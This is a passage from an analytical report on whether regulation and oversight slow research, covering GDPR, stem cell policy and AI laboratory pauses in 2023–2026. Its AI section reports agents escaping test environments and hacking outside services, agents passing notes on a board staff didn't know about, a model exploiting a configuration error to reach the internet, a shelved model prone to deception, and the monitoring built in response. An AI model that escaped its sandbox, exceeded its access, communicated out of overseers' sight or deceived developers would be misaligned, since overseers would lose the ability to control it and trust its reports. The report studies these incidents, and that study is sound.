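A rule that discourages half of all app launches will prevent some successes as well as thousands of apps that nobody would have used, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly the same proportion as the total. They estimated that the benefit people get from apps would eventually fall by about a third. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better privacy that users didn't notice.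 Apps did become less intrusive after the law, although they had already been moving in that direction.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. Google announced new technical requirements for apps in December 2017, then began its largest removal of old apps so far. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store barely changed around the time the GDPR began to apply.

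Google's clear-out convincingly explains many of the departures, but it explains the fall in new apps less well. Janßen and colleagues found that launches also halved on Apple's store, where Google had no control. The decline on both stores began well before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been filling up. Researchers have no good comparison group for separating these explanations, because the GDPR covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based.

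A survey in the same study provides more direct but narrower evidence. Of 650 German developers who answered in October 2019, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, but respondents could name the law as their reason. The survey is good evidence that the GDPR stopped some apps, but weaker evidence that it stopped as many as a third.

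### Stem cells after 2001

Governments can also slow research by refusing to pay for it. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The method destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could support research only on cell lines (populations of cells grown in a laboratory) that already existed. Researchers could still use private or state money to create and study new lines. The policy allowed the first federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells, but before the 2000 election scientists had expected more generous terms.

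Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, studied the policy's effect by counting the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on these cells. They counted citing papers by American and foreign authors separately. For comparison, they used papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. It became a major field at about the same time, and the policy didn't affect it.

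Over the whole period after the policy, American output was about 35–40% below what the researchers expected. It was 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

The 25 leading American universities lost about 33% on average and recovered almost completely, while other institutions lost about 46% and recovered only partly. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep the work physically separate from anything federally funded, so some of its professors maintained two laboratories. Other American scientists worked with scientists abroad, and papers by these joint teams fell sharply in 2001 but showed no lasting loss.

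By contrast, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect on American research in a count of 1,847 papers published between 1999 and 2010. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, the same share as for papers on RNA interference.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Vakili and colleagues also found a slow start followed by a recovery. Researchers worldwide published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early loss barely changes the decade's total. Whether the loss mattered depends on how valuable the early work was. Patients lose out if a therapy arrives three years late, even if the number of papers eventually catches up.

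Legal bans seem to have had a larger effect than the American funding limits. Vakili and colleagues looked at ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, whose tight restrictions often made embryonic stem cell research illegal. These countries contributed to 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Countries with permissive rules contributed to 37% of the RNA interference papers and 54% of the stem cell papers. Public attitudes may explain part of the difference, since countries that banned the research probably also had fewer people who wanted to do it.

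### California's money

In 2004 California committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research, largely in response to the federal limits. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*, a study co-written by Joe Staudt, compared the state with a synthetic control, a mix of other states. California produced about 20% more stem cell papers than the control, apparently because of the funding, and the average quality of the papers hardly changed.

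An average of $300 million a year was a lot of money for this field. Furman and colleagues report that in 2005 the federal government spent about $550 million on all stem cell research, of which only $24 million went to human embryonic cells. Buildings and clinical trials cost a lot and produce few papers, and a count of papers would miss any treatments they led to, so an extra 20% may be a better return than it looks.

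As with the wartime research contracts, some of California's gain may have come at other states' expense. Vakili and colleagues found that stem cell papers became concentrated in states with their own funding, while output in states without it declined after about 2007. California's programme is good evidence that directing oversight can attract research to a place, but weaker evidence of how much new research it creates.

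### Uncertainty as a cause

American stem cell output was already 51% below expectation in 2001, although Bush announced his policy only in August of that year. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have caused some of this shortfall. The 2000 election left scientists unsure whether the new administration would support the field, and the NIH stopped considering grant proposals that it had invited a few months earlier.

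The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly either. Furman and colleagues assume a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so many of the papers missing in 2001 would have come from projects begun in 2000, mostly before the election. Uncertainty may have caused some of the decline in 2001, but the field was small and something else probably contributed.

In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, written for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue that research on the effects of rules is mixed, while research on uncertainty consistently finds harm, especially to small firms. Their reasoning is sound, particularly for investments that a company can't recover if the rules change.

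Their conclusion that uncertainty does more harm than rules is harder to support. An effect that appears consistently across studies can still be smaller than one that appears less often. Some of their evidence also concerns quite different kinds of uncertainty, such as doubt about interest rates.

A good test would measure both causes in the same industry. The study of first-of-a-kind medical devices comes close because it shows that clearer guidelines sped up the FDA's reviews, but it does not show how long the reviews would have taken under lighter rules.

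The German app developers' answers suggest the opposite. Asked what was difficult about complying with the GDPR, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and only 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. But they answered more than a year after the law took effect, when they had had time to learn the rules. Uncertainty might have ranked higher in early 2018.

The two causes often occur together, because a new law brings both new duties and uncertainty about what they mean. The uncertainty usually fades sooner than the duties do, so early studies tend to count harm from uncertainty as harm from the rule itself. This may partly explain why McEntaggart and colleagues found in their review that regulation looks worse in its first few years.

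### Time spent on paperwork

Rules can also slow research by taking up scientists' time. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and research agencies, has surveyed thousands of scientists with federal grants. The scientists estimated that administrative requirements took 42% of their time on federally funded projects in 2005 and 2012, and 44% in 2018.

These figures cover much more than ethics and safety review, though people often use them to show the burden of regulation. They include time spent writing grant applications and progress reports, hiring staff and managing budgets. Scientists would have to do some of this work even without safety rules. The time spent on applications is closer to the problem Szilard complained about with grant committees.

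The scientists were also estimating from memory, since few researchers record how they spend each hour, and people remember annoying tasks well. Those who resented the paperwork may have been more likely to answer the survey. A diary study, in which scientists noted what they were doing at random moments, would give better figures. It would still not show how much research the paperwork prevented, because a scientist who spends an hour on a form may also notice a flaw in an experiment while filling it in.

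### Why the estimates differ

Studies disagree partly because they count different things. The GDPR makes apps that collect personal data more expensive to run, and gives companies a reason to buy technology that protects that data. The same law could therefore lead to both fewer apps and more privacy patents.

The percentages also refer to totals of very different sizes. Suppose embryonic stem cells made up 0.1% of American research. A 40% loss in that field would reduce the country's research by 0.04%, even if none of the scientists moved to other work. The French estimate of 5.4% covers the whole economy, so it represents a far larger loss despite the smaller percentage.

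The period a study covers also affects what it finds. A study of stem cells that ended in 2003 would have found a collapse, while one that covered the decade found almost no effect. Janßen and colleagues had less than a year and a half of data after the GDPR took effect, so they could not have seen a slow recovery. A later recovery is less likely under the French labour rules, because they are much older than the data on them and firms have had plenty of time to adapt.

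The effect of a rule also depends on how easily people can avoid it. Stem cell researchers could turn to donors, state governments or foreign partners, and the best-connected laboratories did so within a few years. French firms can avoid the labour rules only by staying small, which reduces innovation. Medical device makers could not legally reach American patients without FDA review, which may be why Rogers found such a large response when the FDA relaxed it.

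Few of these studies measured the harm that the rules were supposed to prevent. Aghion and colleagues counted patents, not workplace injuries, and patent counts can't show whether European rules protected anyone's privacy. The app study recorded how much personal data apps asked for, but nobody has put a convincing value on the improvement. The studies are therefore much more informative about the speed of research than about its safety.

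## AI development under company boards and governments since 2023

Economists could compare French firms on either side of a 50-employee threshold. They can't make a similar comparison for frontier models, the AI models among the most capable when released, because only a handful of companies build them. Most of the evidence is a list of dates on which a company or a government stopped something and later let it resume. The time between the stop and the resumption isn't always a delay.

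In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory agreed. Yet none released a clearly stronger model in that time, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Someone who looked only at release dates might conclude that the letter had worked.

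### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI in 2023 and could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. By the night of 21 November the company had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

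Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted less than five days. The only product it visibly delayed was a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had promised for late November 2023 and opened on 10 January 2024, about six weeks late.

There is little evidence that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 to slow down a reckless company for the sake of safety, although people often describe the firing that way. A law firm hired by the company concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so concerns about safety may have contributed to the loss of trust.

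OpenAI's board could legally stop the company's work, but it had almost no practical power to do so because the staff could have carried on at Microsoft. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the company obeys its committee's vote.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's later decisions to slow down came from a written policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under this policy, the company won't release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" level requires safeguards during development too. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The people with the most to gain from a release therefore make the main decision, as they did at the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1956. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might adjust the policy's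 requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Armstrong and colleagues would expect of a company in a race.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused development for safety reasons. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

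On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would test the model further and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. A limited set of organisations got the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI never published its original planned release date, so the exact delay is unknown, but the August decision delayed this release by at most 27 days, or about six weeks at most if the two-week pause is included. OpenAI also held a large training run for future versions until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

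The second pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). During the pause, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its assigned task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

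GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out between 1 and 31 October, OpenAI's customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. They may not have lost much by waiting. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, so most of the training wasn't wasted. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company also released two other models of the 6.1 generation in the meantime. According to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, might have done equally well, but nobody outside the company can check.

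### The price of monitoring

OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after that release, that requiring stronger evidence of safety slows releases but also makes the company more confident about going ahead. EconoTimes's account of the post gives no figure for the slowdown.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes closest to giving a figure for how much oversight slows development. After the July incident, the company made more use of AI systems to monitor other AI systems during training and testing. It estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, the same work would take 1.2 times as long. If all of OpenAI's research were monitored this way, a year of it would take about 2.4 months longer, far more than the 25 days of the two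 pauses. The actual delay must be smaller, because the monitoring covers only part of what the company does. Still, permanent monitoring that few people notice might slow research more than a widely reported pause.

A shortage of chips might have slowed OpenAI's next models even without the safety pauses. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power. Jackson expected sceptics to dismiss the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. That makes it less likely that OpenAI invented a safety problem to hide a technical one.

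### Incidents and what changed after them

Before July, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. For months, its agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board that staff didn't know about, Forlini reports. Afterwards OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. If safety staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the work. By November the company could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to EconoTimes.

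So the incident brought tighter oversight, at least inside the company, but it is harder to say whether the models became safer. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the British government's AI Security Institute reported in late September that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson adds that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret. OpenAI's result has a different weakness, because a company that has just had an accident will naturally train its next model to avoid that kind of accident. In the extra weeks, OpenAI probably fixed a particular fault without making the model safe in general.

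The September escape can also support either view. A model reached the internet despite two months of work on the barriers, but this time the monitors detected it and the company stopped.

Anthropic and Meta had separately reported similar escapes during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. In the break-even formula, *L* is the length of the halt after an accident. It was a few weeks for polio vaccination after the Cutter incident. In July 2026 one company stopped some of its training and its main rival didn't, so *L* was close to zero for the field. A company that weighs only lost time therefore has less reason to prevent an accident at a rival.

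OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's refusal are the closest this history has to a comparison between an affected group and an unaffected one. The comparison is weak because it includes only two companies and because OpenAI paused for reasons specific to its own agents and model.

Governments reacted more slowly than OpenAI. American lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had left test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. That count is a poor guide to whether the problem was growing, because a company that watches its models more closely will find more escapes, just as closely supervised drug trials report more side effects.

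### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as participants. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

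None of these evaluators can forbid a release or a training run, so they are not governance bodies and need not delay anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's earlier work inside several companies, which assessed each company as a whole. METR intends to repeat such assessments periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. A launch therefore does not have to wait for a report, but a dangerous model could be on sale before the next assessment.

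The evaluators might still affect the pace of development indirectly, if an unfavorable report alarmed customers or gave a government grounds to act. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could decline to take part next time. The arrangements are only weeks old, and neither company has yet attributed a delay to them.

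### American and European governments

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the strongest AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

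A company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will probably treat a request as an order. Officials can test a model while the company finishes its own tests, so the 30 days don't necessarily mean a 30-day delay, but outsiders can't tell how often the two overlap. Officials won't say how the framework operates, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). This regulatory uncertainty might slow companies down more than a published 30-day rule would.

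Europe has delayed AI products for longer, mostly through laws that weren't written for AI. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after making changes. Google planned to launch its chatbot, Bard, in the EU in mid-June 2023, but the Irish regulator objected that it had not seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks, and the launch slipped to 13 July. In June 2024, the same regulator asked Meta not to train AI on Europeans' posts. Meta then shelved the European launch of its assistant and released a limited version nine months later.

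Apple's case comes closer to a controlled comparison. In October 2024 the company released its Apple Intelligence AI features, but withheld them from European iPhones until 31 March 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Europeans could use the features on Macs from the start, and the law's rules for large platforms applied to the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so the law very likely caused the five-month delay. Many Europeans lost less than five months, though, because the features didn't work in French or German until the spring. Critics of the law would blame the EU for the delay, while its supporters could answer that Apple chose to withhold the features to pressure regulators.

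These delays affected the use of AI but had little effect on discovery or development, which mostly happened elsewhere. The number of AI patents in Europe kept growing after the EU proposed its AI Act, but patent counts do not measure delays in use.

The AI Act has barely been tested. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the agents that had hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the EU could keep a finished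 model off the market but do little about accidents in testing.

Company policy may also be stricter than the law. OpenAI says its framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements in Europe and California. Where that is true, a law adds paperwork but no delay until the company relaxes its policy.

### Delays and releases compared

| What waited | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|
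| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy regulator | 4 weeks |
| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Google, after a regulator objected | About a month |
| Meta's assistant in the EU, 2024–25 | Meta, after a regulator's request | 9 months |
| Apple Intelligence on European iPhones, 2024–25 | Apple, citing EU law | 5 months |
| Two Anthropic models, 2026 | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| Some training at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | 14 days |
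| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | At most 27 days after the August decision |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's strongest models, autumn 2026 | OpenAI | 11 days |
| A successor to GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | 17 to 47 days |

All of these delays are short by the standards of other technologies. The American review of two new reactors at Vogtle took about four years, and mitochondrial donation took longer. But AI companies also release products much faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, or about one every 12 days. At that rate, Google could have released between one and four models in the extra 17 to 47 days that OpenAI's customers waited.

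OpenAI released at least seven models between 3 September and 17 November, even though it paused its most advanced training for 11 days and abandoned a flagship in that period. Counting releases, like counting patents, treats small and large advances alike, and several of the seven were smaller or cheaper versions. The time between flagships is a better measure. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and the gap would have been between 28 and 58 days if OpenAI had not abandoned the other flagship.

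OpenAI seems to have kept its position despite the delay. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pauses, but rankings can't show that.

### The argument over pacing

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories worried that if a halt ever became necessary, nobody would have a way to agree on one or check that others were obeying it. They were not asking for an immediate halt.

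In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for the leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

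The wait is as long as the 75-day gap between OpenAI's last two flagship models, so applying it to every flagship could roughly double the time between generations. But it would apply only to much stronger models, and a company could keep selling products and doing other research while it waited.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that companies were asking for rules that would serve their own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one can, and Thomas found that drug regulation favoured large firms in this way. But the waiting period would first delay whichever company was ahead, which may well be Anthropic. Jackson counts Musk's company among those trailing, and a trailing company gains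 when the leader has to wait. Self-interest could therefore explain why all four men support the plan, though their interests are not all the same, and their support is weak evidence about whether the plan would work.

Other critics fear that the United States would lose ground to China. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If Chinese laboratories didn't wait, one wait of 60 to 90 days would erase between a third of that lead and all of it, and a few waits would erase even a six-month lead. But if Chinese laboratories learn partly by studying American models, slower American releases would slow them too, and the lead would shrink less.

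OpenAI has a similar fear about its rivals in general. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants all developers to observe the same limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limits as confidence in safety grows, much like the adaptive limit in *Technology Speed Limits*. It hasn't said where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a government rather than a company should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because every company has a financial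 reason to have the best model on the market.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on people and organisations, which change more slowly. A hospital that needs three years to reorganise its work around AI would barely be affected if a model arrived 47 days late. On this view, overseeing releases does little to slow the use of AI or protect society, which would do better to reform its institutions and become more resilient.

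Their argument is most convincing for hospitals, schools and government offices. It is weaker for AI laboratories, which can use a new model the day it is ready and have a strong incentive to do so. Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. If automation does greatly speed up research, Amodei's waiting period would apply where a stronger model has its fastest effect. Otherwise, the wait would be less harmful than its critics fear but also less useful.

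### Research inside the laboratories

A model's release date may come long after the work on it finished. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months release dates did not show that the model existed.

They are just as uninformative about models that a company withholds. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers, but the developers learned from building and testing it. They might also have used it in their own research, though OpenAI has said that, since GPT-6 Astra, such models must pass an alignment test before internal use. Withholding a model might even speed up research a little by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers. Conversely, a pause in training might delay a model unknown outside the company.

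OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules, but did not say how long the delays were. It has reason to emphasise them when it asks for rules that would also bind its rivals, and to play them down to investors before it sells shares to the public.

The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gave it non-public information on trends in the pace of progress, but they decided how much of it METR could publish. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has changed over time. If the figures are frequent enough, outsiders could check whether perplexity stopped falling during a pause. But models learn to predict text mainly in the first stage of training, and OpenAI's summer pause was in reinforcement learning, which comes later, so perplexity might have kept falling throughout it.
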